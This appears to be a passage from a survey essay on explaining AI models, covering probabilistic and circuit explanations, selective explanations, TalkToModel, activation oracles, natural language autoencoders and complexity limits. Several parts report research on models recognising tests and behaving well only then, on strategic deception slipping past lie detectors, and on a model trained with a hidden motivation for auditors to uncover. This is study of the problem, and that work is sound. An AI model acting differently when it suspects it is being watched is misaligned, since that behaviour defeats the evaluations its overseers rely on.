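Even a subset-minimal explanation may be too long for anyone to use. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) cites a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller to argue that explanations with more than nine factors are probably too large for people. It studies explanations that trade certainty for brevity. For inputs that match such an explanation, the model must give the same output with at least some probability δ, such as 95%, rather than every time.

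An explanation can be much shorter if it only has to make the result very likely, rather than guarantee it. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 yes-or-no factors. The first is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth one, and the model accepts any total of at least 1,250. If an input has every factor, the smallest set that guarantees acceptance has 251 members, the first factor and any 250 others. But if only the first factor is fixed and the other 999 are set at random, those 999 will contribute about 500 points on average and almost never fewer than 250. The first factor alone therefore leads to acceptance with a probability of at least 0.999999.

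A reader would probably gain little from the other 250 factors. Subercaseaux and colleagues similarly expect a bank customer whose application failed to care more about getting a short explanation than about whether it holds for 95% or 94.9997% of similar applicants. They also warn that a bank that promises 95% and delivers less could mislead its customers and face legal trouble.

Lower thresholds can produce uninformative explanations. In the loan model, five of the eight possible inputs lead to approval. At a 60% threshold, the empty set is a valid explanation, because a random applicant has a 62.5% chance of approval. At a 70% threshold, a steady income is a valid explanation, although the model rejects applicants who have only a steady income.

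The probabilities also depend on how likely each input is assumed to be. Subercaseaux and colleagues assume that every combination of the remaining factors is equally likely, as do Izza and colleagues. Among real applicants, some combinations are more common than others. People with steady incomes, for example, may be more likely to have guarantors. An explanation that is right for 95% of possible combinations might therefore be right for a higher or much lower share of the bank's actual customers.

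The deletion algorithm is also less reliable when an explanation doesn't have to guarantee the result, because adding a factor can then make the explanation worse. For example, if a model refuses an applicant because of high debt, adding the applicant's good income to the explanation may lower the probability of refusal.

For example, suppose a model accepts a form if two fields are both filled in or both blank. Each field has ten equally likely values, one of which is "blank", and the applicant has left both blank. Fixing both fields guarantees acceptance. Fixing only one lowers the probability of acceptance to 10%, because the other field must also be blank. Fixing neither gives 82%, because 81 of the 100 combinations have both fields filled in and one has both blank. With a threshold of 80%, the deletion algorithm keeps both fields, although the empty set also meets the threshold.

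Izza and colleagues call an explanation locally minimal if removing any single factor makes it fail. A locally minimal explanation is always subset-minimal under a strict guarantee, but not always under a probabilistic one. In their experiments on decision trees and other simple classifiers, the explanations the algorithm found were still almost always subset-minimal.

### From inputs to circuits

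Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply these ideas to circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs and replace the activity of all other components with zeros or averages. Hadad and colleagues want proof that the circuit still matches the model when the inputs or the replacement values vary. Their first test covers every input within a small distance of the original. The second lets the components outside the circuit take any values they would take on such inputs. To run the first test, they join the model to a copy of the circuit, give both the same input, and use a verifier to check whether their outputs could ever differ by more than a set tolerance.

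They distinguish four grades of minimality with a toy network that takes two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂. It has six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The network combines its components with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Two identical components cancel out, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network's output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if its components also combine to give x₂ for every input.

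| Grade | Requirement | Example | How it could be smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a component whose removal breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆} | v₆ can go |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit within it is faithful | {v₂, v₄} | a different circuit, {v₁}, is smaller |
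| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} | it cannot |

The circuit {v₂, v₄} is faithful because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂, but neither component alone gives x₂. Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit. By their definitions, it is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five components changes the output. The full network shows the difference between quasi-minimality and local minimality more clearly.

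In the same example, the deletion algorithm can return five components, although v₁ alone would be enough. If it starts with all six, it can drop v₆ but then can't remove any others.

### Why monotonicity matters

The algorithm fails here because faithfulness is not monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the toy network, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not, because v₂ changes the output unless something cancels its effect.

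If faithfulness is monotonic, the deletion algorithm always reaches a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose its result contained a smaller faithful circuit. The result would then include some component that the smaller circuit lacks. When the algorithm tested that component, the circuit without it still contained the smaller one, so by monotonicity it was also faithful. The algorithm would therefore have removed the component, which contradicts its being in the result.

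Components that work against the output can break monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs between 0 and 1, removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so the deletion algorithm keeps them all, even though removing the first two together would leave the output unchanged. In GPT-2 small, the heads that lower the correct name's score may have a similar effect.

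Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit must pass both of their tests, and the test of outside components must draw on at least the range of inputs used in the other test. Components must also be able to take any combination of the values they can take separately. A component added to the circuit then takes its normal value, which it could already have taken outside the circuit, so adding it creates no new way to fail. The condition on combinations is hard to meet, because components that respond to similar things tend to be active together, and some combinations may never occur.

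Where monotonicity holds, circuits have a counterpart to contrastive explanations. Hadad and colleagues call a set of components a blocking set if every faithful circuit must include at least one of them. A smallest faithful circuit is therefore a smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets, meaning a smallest set that includes at least one component from each. The smallest hitting set of only some blocking sets still gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In tests on single images of handwritten digits, some circuits from the deletion algorithm were as small as this limit allowed.

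Blocking sets also reveal the backups that a subset-minimal circuit leaves out. In the loan model, {c} explains the approval, but preventing it would require changing both members of a blocking set, either {a, c} or {b, c}.

### Results on small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues compared their provable method with an ordinary search on four small vision networks. Both used the deletion algorithm and set the components outside the circuit to zero. The ordinary search checked each circuit on only three sample images, while the provable method checked it on every image within a small distance of them. The researchers then used a verifier to count how many of the final circuits stayed within the tolerance for all those nearby images. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

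| Network | Method | Average time | Average circuit size | Circuits that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 31 neurons | sampling | 0.31 seconds | 12.6 | 19.2% |
| MNIST, 31 neurons | provable | 612 seconds | 15.8 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 72 filters | sampling | 0.23 seconds | 16.5 | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 72 filters | provable | 2,971 seconds | 19.2 | 100% |

The provable circuits held in every case because the method accepts only circuits that are proven to hold. The more informative result is the ordinary circuits' failure rate on images that a person could hardly tell from the originals. Hadad and colleagues describe the circuit sizes as comparable, though the provable circuits were about a quarter larger on MNIST and a sixth larger on CIFAR-10.

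The size of the gap depends on what the circuit has to preserve. In the main test, the circuit's score for the correct class had to stay within a fixed distance of the model's score. Hadad and colleagues also tried a criterion that only required the correct class to outscore the next-highest class by a large enough margin. On MNIST, 73% of the ordinary circuits met this criterion, with an average of 5.2 neurons. The provable circuits needed 12.0, so the guarantee more than doubled the size of the explanation under this criterion.

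A wider guarantee also required more components. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel on MNIST to change five times as much as in the main test, none of the ordinary circuits met the guarantee, and the provable circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons.

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. The best verifiers can prove some properties of networks with millions of parameters, but transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are still very hard for them to handle. Finding one circuit in the MNIST network, which has only 10,479 parameters, took about ten minutes.

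## The view that an explanation should be selected for a purpose and a person

Someone who asks why a bank refused a loan usually wants to know what made it refuse rather than approve, and one or two reasons are normally enough. Researchers who favour selective explanations want AI systems to give the same kind of answer. They think an explanation is meant to serve a particular person's need, so it is often right to leave out most of the relevant factors. A complete list would include factors that the person already knows or has no use for, and a set of factors that guarantees the result might include them too.

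The case for this view rests largely on research about how people explain events. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2017) surveyed over 250 social science publications on explanation and reviewed a selection of them. He concludes that people rarely, if ever, expect to hear the complete cause of an event, and that they pick one or two causes from a very large number. One story used in psychology experiments describes a fatal car accident in a few paragraphs, yet a diagram of its causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. Miller complains that most designers of explainable AI rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Because they know the models so well, they are badly placed to judge what would help a lay user.

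### How people choose among causes

Most why-questions contain a comparison, even if the speaker doesn't state it. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. To explain why the fact happened and the foil did not, people look for differences between the two cases. Suppose a program labels a picture as a fly, and a user asks why it isn't a beetle. Both have six legs, so the number of legs doesn't answer the question. In Miller's simplified table of species, flies have five eyes and beetles have two, so the number of eyes is a good answer.

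When several differences remain, people prefer abnormal causes. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, but the explosion also required oxygen in the atmosphere. People cite the seals because every shuttle launches into an atmosphere with oxygen, and most have sound seals. People also prefer intentional causes. In one experiment, participants considered an accident on an icy road, where the water that froze had come from someone deliberately spraying the road, from someone spilling it, or from a storm. They rated the deliberate act as a better explanation than the spill, and the spill as a better one than the storm.

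People also favour causes that are necessary, causes that are sufficient on their own, and causes that would still have produced the outcome under somewhat different conditions. These preferences can conflict. For the applicant in the earlier loan model with a steady income, low debt and a guarantor, no factor was necessary but the guarantor alone was sufficient, so someone who favoured sufficient causes would mention only the guarantor.

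Miller also describes Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. A factor's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. For the applicant with all three factors, the decision depends on income only once the guarantor is removed, so N is 1 and income has a responsibility of ½. Low debt and the guarantor also score ½. If the applicant had no guarantor, income and low debt would each score 1.

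The best selection also depends on what the listener knows. In one study, participants read a police report about a man called George who had assaulted someone after a school fight, then explained the assault to another person. They talked about the circumstances of the fight if they believed this person already knew about George's character, and about his character if they believed the person already knew the circumstances. Halpern and Pearl turned this idea into a formal definition. They represent the listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible, and an explanation supplies facts that rule some of them out.

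Extra detail can mislead people as well as waste their time. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. People apparently assumed that the facts mattered because someone had mentioned them. The effect disappeared in a follow-up where participants learned that the facts were a random selection. A bank that listed a dozen minor factors might therefore lead an applicant to underestimate the main one.

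These findings describe how people explain things to one another, which doesn't settle how an AI system should explain itself. Miller calls the selection biased. For example, participants who imagined being relatives of the driver killed in the car accident tended to say "if only" about that driver's actions, while those who imagined being relatives of the other driver more often pictured that driver acting differently. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Selective Explanations* that users often need an explanation to notice when an AI system is wrong. People who explain their own decisions seldom try to help the listener find flaws in them, so human habits may be a poor guide here.

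### Selecting for a task

An explanation can also be selective because a task requires only a partial understanding of the model, whoever the reader is. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind defended this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had previously hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable proxy task, and looks for whatever understanding that task requires.

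Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about what was happening inside the model, but Google DeepMind comments that "partial understanding sufficed".

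The team gives several reasons for abandoning its earlier goal. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns of activity, sometimes across several layers. Methods for separating these concepts leave errors that do not appear to be going away. Backup components, like those in GPT-2 small, distort the results of experiments that disable parts of a model. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so researchers would have a much more complicated process to explain.

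The team also came to distrust general measures of progress. In 2024 it worked on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's activity into recognisable features. It measured how accurately they could reconstruct that activity, but struggled to say what a given error meant in practice. It learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

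The Sonnet example is good evidence that a partial explanation can be enough to change a behaviour researchers already suspect, but weaker evidence about behaviours they don't suspect. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate may have been higher than 8%. Gao's worry about methods that work for unknown reasons also applies, since the same subtraction might fail on the next model. Google DeepMind acknowledges a related risk in its own approach, which is that a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions could do very well on a test and still miss strategic deception.

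In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton could not have said in advance how mechanics would be useful. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Google DeepMind's position is milder than this exchange suggests, since it considers complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, though it thinks an additional researcher would usually achieve more elsewhere. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, described the hope as catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. Nobody has shown that current methods reach that level on a large model.

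### Who decides what to include?

Schneider proposes two ways to choose what to explain when an output is too complex to explain in full. Users could ask about the aspects that interest them, or the system could choose. Schneider calls the second kind of explanation dynamic because what it covers varies between outputs. A conventional attribution map is static because it gives every pixel of every image a relevance score. A dynamic explanation might cover only why an image contains a red car (to make the scene livelier) and leave out the trees and the sky. For the next image, it might explain only the snow.

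A system that selects explanations needs a rule for choosing them. Schneider suggests it could look for the most surprising properties of the output, those that affect its audience most, or the explanation the user will find most satisfying. These rules can produce very different results. Maximising satisfaction is the riskiest, because a user may be satisfied with a false explanation. Schneider says little about how to find the right properties and lists this as an open problem.

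Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, says explanations should depend on the reader's expertise, what is at stake, and whether the reader needs to understand a decision or challenge it. A developer looking for a fault may need scores for each input, while a patient using a diagnostic chatbot may prefer an analogy. An applicant who was refused credit needs enough information to contest the refusal.

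The organisation that provides an explanation may leave things out to serve its own purposes rather than the reader's. Schneider describes an experiment in which people negotiating prices with a language model asked for its decision criteria and used the answers to get better deals. A company may reasonably want to prevent this, but it could use the same argument to withhold information that customers need.

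### A contrast question

The simplest way for a system to select factors is to compare the case with another and remove what they have in common. Suppose a bank's model scores each application from 0 to 10 on each of twelve factors and approves it if the total is at least 60. One applicant scores 49 and asks why another was approved with 67.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
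| Income | 9 | 9 |
| Time in current job | 6 | 6 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 6 |
| Savings | 5 | 5 |
| Housing | 5 | 5 |
| Length of loan | 4 | 4 |
| Size of loan | 3 | 3 |
| Age | 3 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 7 |
| Existing debts | 2 | 8 |
| Postcode | 2 | 5 |
| Recent credit applications | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 49 | 67 |

All twelve factors are relevant to the refusal in the formal sense, so a complete explanation must list them all. The smallest set that guarantees refusal has nine factors. It can leave out income, time in the job and length of credit history, because full marks for all three would add only 9 points and bring the total to 58. But any four factors could together add at least 14 points, enough for approval.

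The contrast question specifies a particular foil, which reduces the list to four factors: missed payments, debts, postcode and recent credit applications. If the question were only what could have changed the decision, there would be 55 minimal answers. No single factor could supply the missing 11 points, but 47 pairs could, and so could eight sets of three that contain none of those pairs.

A different foil would produce a different explanation. Another foil could be someone who matches the refused applicant in every respect, except that this person wants a smaller loan for a shorter time and gets full marks for both. This person scores 62 in total, and the bank approves the loan. Compared with this person, the applicant was refused because of the size and length of the loan, and the explanation doesn't mention debts. Both explanations are true, so whoever chooses the foil can steer the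 explanation without saying anything false.

If the user doesn't name a foil, the system has to supply one. Miller suggests using a typical case. For example, a program that diagnoses glaucoma could compare the patient with typical people who don't have the disease. This works if the patient wants to know what is unusual about their case, but they may have a different question in mind.

### A model of the reader

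Four factors may still be too many, or the wrong ones, so Lai and colleagues add a second model that predicts what the reader would want to see. They distinguish three goals. Relevance favours factors the reader considers important for the task. Abnormality favours factors that would surprise the reader, which may help an engineer find errors. Changeability favours factors the reader can change.

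They tested the idea with a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. An existing method called LIME first estimates how much each word contributed to the classification, by fitting a simpler model to the original model's behaviour near that one review. The ten words with the highest scores form the unselected explanation. The system then adapts it to the reader as follows:

1. The reader looks at ten sample reviews and either picks out the important words or marks which of the AI's highlighted words deserve their place. The samples contain influential words that also occur in many other reviews.
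2. A small statistical model learns from about 100 of these judgements. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so it can make predictions about words that the reader has not judged. A reader who picked "dull" would probably also pick "boring".
3. When the AI classifies a new review, the small model predicts which of the ten words the reader would consider irrelevant, and the system turns those words grey.

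Lai and colleagues greyed the words out because hiding them would remove information about how the AI reached its answer. For tasks that need this information, such as debugging, they suggest keeping the original explanation and adding highlights. They also tried using judgements from a panel of similar people, which spares each reader the first step but gives everyone the same selection. In their experiments, they found some evidence that selection made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

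Lai and colleagues found that readers tended to reject words that pointed against a review's overall verdict, even when the AI had correctly marked them as evidence for the other side. They decided that these rejections were unreliable and instead used as negative examples randomly chosen words that the reader had not selected. A system that followed readers' rejections might make its explanations less complete by hiding the evidence against a decision, such as the good income of an applicant whom the bank refused.

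For the refused loan, the same method could give three readers very different explanations. Lai and colleagues suggest asking applicants which factors they could change and loan officers which ones matter for assessing risk. For auditors, they give an example about predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes, where the question is which factors could make a prediction unfair. A similar question would apply to loans. Here is one plausible set of results:

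| Reader | Purpose | Factors selected | Some relevant factors not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Get approved next time | debts, recent credit applications | size and length of loan |
| Loan officer | Assess the risk | income, time in job, missed payments, debts, recent credit applications | age, postcode |
| Auditor | Check for unfair treatment | age, postcode | debts, missed payments |

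The applicant's explanation keeps the four factors in the contrast except missed payments, which are in the past, and the postcode, which is hard to change. The advice is useful, because matching the approved applicant on the other two, debts and recent credit applications, would bring the total to exactly 60. But asking for a smaller, shorter loan might be much easier, and the contrast had already removed loan size and length before the system identified which factors the applicant could change. A better system would identify those factors first and then choose the foil.

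The applicant's contrast would help the auditor even less, because both applicants lost seven points for their age and the comparison therefore leaves age out. The auditor needs a different foil, such as the same application with a different age. Even then, an auditor who tested age and postcode separately would find that neither could reverse the refusal, since full marks for age would raise the total only to 56 and full marks for postcode only to 57. Full marks for both would raise it to 64 and secure approval.

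### Turning a question into a query

A dialogue system can let readers ask for the explanation they want, instead of relying on a model of the reader to predict it. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers questions about any classifier for tabular data. A language model translates each question into a short program, other software runs the program on the classifier, and the results go into a prewritten sentence.

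The programs combine a fixed set of operations, which can select the cases the user is asking about, change a factor, list the most important factors, find changes that would reverse a prediction, or look for patterns in the classifier's errors. Suppose the loan officer asks, "What if the debts fell to the approved applicant's level?" The system would select the refused application, change the debts and run the classifier again. The total would be 55, so the application would still be refused. If the officer then asked, "And if the recent applications did too?", the system would have to keep the earlier change in place. The total would then be 60, and the application would be approved. TalkToModel handles such follow-up questions with operations that retrieve earlier parts of the conversation.

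To avoid having people write thousands of training examples, Slack and colleagues wrote templates with gaps. The system fills these with the names and values in each new data set, which typically gives 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and programs. While the language model writes a program, the system blocks any token that would break the rules of the programming language. The prepared sentences also prevent the model from inventing results. However, a valid program can still be the wrong one for the question. On a set of questions about German credit data, the best version produced exactly the right program for 63.5% of the questions, and for 44.6% of those that needed a combination of operations absent from the training examples.

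TalkToModel can misread a question and give a correct answer to a different one. It describes the cases and changes it used so that an attentive user can spot the mistake. Slack and colleagues report that its programming language can express 30 of 31 typical questions from a list based on interviews with designers of AI products. In their user study, most participants preferred TalkToModel to a conventional dashboard.

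The system also makes a choice that the user doesn't see. Different attribution methods may rank the same factors differently, so it compares four versions of LIME with a version of the Shapley tool SHAP and uses the most faithful ranking. To test a ranking, it adds small random changes to the factors at the top and measures how much the prediction f moves:

movement for the top k factors = average of |f(x) − f(x + noise on those k factors)|

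The test adds up these movements for k = 1, 2, 3, up to half the number of factors. A ranking scores high if the factors it puts first strongly affect the prediction. With twelve factors, the test stops at the top six, so two rankings with the same top six get essentially the same score even if one orders the rest badly. The test is reasonable for a system that mostly answers questions about the most important factors, but a high score doesn't establish that the whole ranking is right.

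### Overview first, detail on request

A system can also show a short explanation first and let the reader open more detailed ones. This reduces the conflict between completeness and brevity, because a factor missing from the first screen is still available. In the loan example, the first screen could show that the application fell 11 points short, mainly because of debts and recent credit applications. The second could show the four differences from the approved applicant, and the third could show all twelve factors with their points.

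Miller illustrates the idea with an imaginary conversation about a picture of a spider. The user asks why the program didn't label it a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. Asked how it knows this, the program highlights the legs in the picture. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it refers to its training examples, where almost all the animals with eight legs were spiders. Each answer is short, but the conversation covers the training data as well as parts of the input. Similarly, TalkToModel summarises the classifier's errors in a few rules and asks whether the user wants a closer look.

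The reader has to know there is something worth asking about. An applicant who sees only debts and recent credit applications has little reason to ask about age. A good first screen would therefore show how many factors it leaves out and how many points the applicant lost on them. In this example, the two factors shown account for 17 of the 71 points the applicant failed to get.

The bank can give that summary only because it has the complete list. Nobody can compile a complete list of the relevant internal components of a large language model, so no final screen can show them all. The system can still offer more detail, but the reader can't tell how much is left out.

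### Asking questions about a model's internal activity

Researchers have recently begun to train language models to describe the internal activity of other language models in ordinary sentences. Activation oracles, introduced in December 2025, are language models that take another model's activity and a question such as "What is the model's goal here?" as input and write an answer. They learn from questions with known answers, such as which words came before or after the point in the text where the researchers recorded the activity. The user's question selects what the answer covers, as in TalkToModel, but the answer comes from a neural network instead of a calculation that the user could repeat.

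Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. It uses three copies of the same language model. The first is the model researchers want to understand, and it stays unchanged. The second, called the verbalizer, receives an activation, which is the list of numbers that represents the first model's activity at one point, and describes it in text. The third, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to recover the original numbers. Researchers train the verbalizer and the reconstructor together, rewarding them when the recovered activation is close to the original.

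The text has to contain whatever helps the reconstructor most. It is uninformative at the start of training, but Anthropic found that it improved as the reconstructions did. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, the text mentioned the rhyme "rabbit" before the model finished the line. In a test of whether the model would delete important files while coding, 16% of the explanations contained signs that the model recognised the test, although it never said so in its reply. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%.

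Anthropic also tested the method on the usual task of an automated or human auditor, which is to find out what is wrong with a model. It trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time when they used the new explanations, and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools.

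Some of the explanations are false. One included the false claim that the model's input contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic points out that readers can catch such an error by checking the input, but that claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. It advises readers to look for themes that recur across explanations rather than rely on single claims, and to confirm what they find by other methods. The errors are unsurprising because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not separately test whether each sentence is true.

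Each explanation also covers only one activation, and a language model has a separate activation for every token at every layer. A reader who looks at a single activation could miss a factor that is absent there but important at a later layer. Anthropic says that the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, which makes it impractical to explain every token of a long conversation. At 200 tokens per activation, explaining a 1,000-token reply at just one layer would take 200,000 tokens.

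The bank's points model doesn't need these methods, because anyone with access to it can look up the twelve scores. They would become useful if the bank replaced it with a language model that reads the whole application and writes a decision. The auditor could then ask an activation oracle whether the model's activity contained information about the applicant's age, or look for references to age in the text produced by a natural language autoencoder. A positive result would suggest that the model had registered the applicant's age, but the model might not have used it in the decision. To find out, the auditor would have to change the age in the application, run the model again and compare the decisions.

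## Must a complete explanation of a complex model be long?

The bank can list every factor because its model adds up only twelve scores. One would expect a more complex model to need a longer complete explanation, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to prove that it must. In these proofs, a complete explanation has to include the relevant factors and describe how they combine, precisely enough for someone to work out the model's output. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has at most 30 relevant inputs to list, but if its outputs follow no pattern, an exact description has to give the output for each of about a billion input combinations.

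These papers also measure length in bits instead of counting factors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits it takes to write down, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. An explanation can be simple by one measure and not by another. For example, "every pixel in the left half of the image" refers to thousands of factors but is only nine words long.

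### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of the string "01" repeated a million times. It has two million characters, but one line of code can print it, so its complexity is very low. The results of two million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the results themselves. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand therefore has a program that saves more than ten bits.

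The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program can begin with a translator for another language. A more serious difficulty is that no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program shows that the complexity is no higher than that program's length, but usually doesn't rule out a shorter one. The first million digits of pi, for example, look random, but a short program computes them.

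A short program may also be useless to a human reader. *Explanation* (2023), which treats an explanation as a program together with its input, gives the example of a weather forecast that a numerical model computes from the day's sensor readings. Nobody could follow the calculation step by step, so the paper ranks explanations by how fast the program runs as well as by how short it is.

A network that learns a game only by playing against itself is a more extreme case. The rules of the game, the training code and the random seed could fit in a small file, and anyone who repeated the training exactly would get the same network. The file is therefore a complete description of the network, but a player who read it would learn almost nothing about why the network chooses one move over another. A limit on length can rule out explanations that are too long to understand, but it can't show that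 a short explanation is understandable.

### A simpler description must be wrong somewhere

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function g intended to give the same outputs as the model f. Let K(f) and K(g) be their Kolmogorov complexities. If g gave the same output as f for every input, any program that computes g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). A simpler g must therefore differ from f on at least one input.

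In the loan model, (a AND b) OR c, dropping b gives the shorter rule "a OR c". This rule is right for seven of the eight possible applicants. It wrongly approves the one who has a steady income but neither low debt nor a guarantor.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that the explanation gets at least one input wrong, possibly only one among trillions. It also compares the explanation with the shortest program that behaves like the model, which may be much shorter than the file of parameters. Rao adds that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones. For example, the rule "approve" is always right for applicants with a guarantor.

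Rao also tries to prove that simple explanations must make large or frequent errors. That would matter much more, but the results do not hold as stated. For example, Rao claims that for almost all yes-or-no functions with random outputs, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation could list the right outputs for 60% of the inputs and give whichever single answer is more common among the rest for all of those. It would be about 40% shorter than the table and wrong for at most 20% of the inputs.

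Another result sets a minimum error for every function whose output changes no faster than a certain rate. But a constant function meets this condition, and it has a tiny explanation with no error.

Rao's method for explaining such functions does work. It divides the possible inputs into a grid and records one output for each cell. Suppose that every input lies between 0 and 1, that the output changes no faster than the inputs do, and that an error of 0.1 is acceptable. The grid then needs 64 cells for two inputs and about 1.1 trillion for ten. The method quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, but a particular model may have a much shorter explanation.

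Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The argument about f and g does not establish this, because a single wrong output might well be negligible.

### An inequality for language models

Language models do not always give the same reply to a prompt, so Suzuki and Wang ask how long an explanation must be to describe the probabilities of all possible replies. They prove that

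−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the prompt and y is a reply to it.
- Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives this reply. With logarithms to base 2, −log Q(y|x) is the reply's surprise in bits. A reply with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. A good model gives low surprise to the right replies.
- e is the explanation of how the model responds to x, and |e| is its length in characters.
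- L is the largest number of bits that any character takes up, which is 7 for plain English text. L|e| is therefore the length of the explanation in bits.
- 2 log(L|e| + 1) is a small allowance for marking where the explanation ends.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it receives x.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the prompt or the reply.

The explanation must be exact enough for a fixed program, which Suzuki and Wang call the interpretation function, to use it to calculate the probability of any reply to any desired precision.

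The proof uses the explanation as part of a program that outputs the reply. Suppose a model has four possible replies, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If we give them the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, the length of each code equals the reply's surprise. Suzuki and Wang use a more general method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into a segment for each reply, as long as the reply's probability, and uses a number inside the segment as the code. This code is at most four bits longer than the reply's surprise.

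Anyone with the explanation can calculate the probabilities, reconstruct the codes and find the reply that a code stands for. The explanation, the code for y and a fixed decoding program therefore together form a program that produces y from x. No such program can be shorter than C(y|x), so if the reply is complex and its code is short, the explanation must be long.

For example, suppose the right reply has a complexity of 10,000 bits and a surprise of 2,000 bits. Ignoring c, the explanation and the allowance for its ending must supply the other 8,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, the explanation needs at least 1,140 characters. A worse model can have a shorter explanation:

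| Complexity of the reply | Surprise | Minimum length of an exact explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 0 bits | 1,425 characters |
| 10,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 1,140 characters |
| 10,000 bits | 6,000 bits | 569 characters |
| 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits | none |

Suzuki and Wang conclude that a good model in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both exact and understandable. Yet 1,140 characters is about 200 words, which would take less than a minute to read at the average speed they cite, 238 words a minute.

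### How long is the minimum in practice?

A program can always print a reply by containing its full text, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of the reply. A 500-word reply has about 2,800 characters, so the inequality can't require its explanation to be much longer than that. Longer replies raise this limit, but for an ordinary reply it is tiny compared with the size of a model.

Suzuki and Wang point out that a model's code and parameters are already a complete explanation, although nobody could use it. Seven billion parameters at only four bits each come to 28 billion bits, which would take someone reading day and night about seven years to get through. The inequality doesn't imply that an exact explanation of one reply must be nearly that long.

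An exact explanation in this sense may not give a reason. If a model always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, then "it always answers Paris" describes its response exactly but does not identify the factors that produced it.

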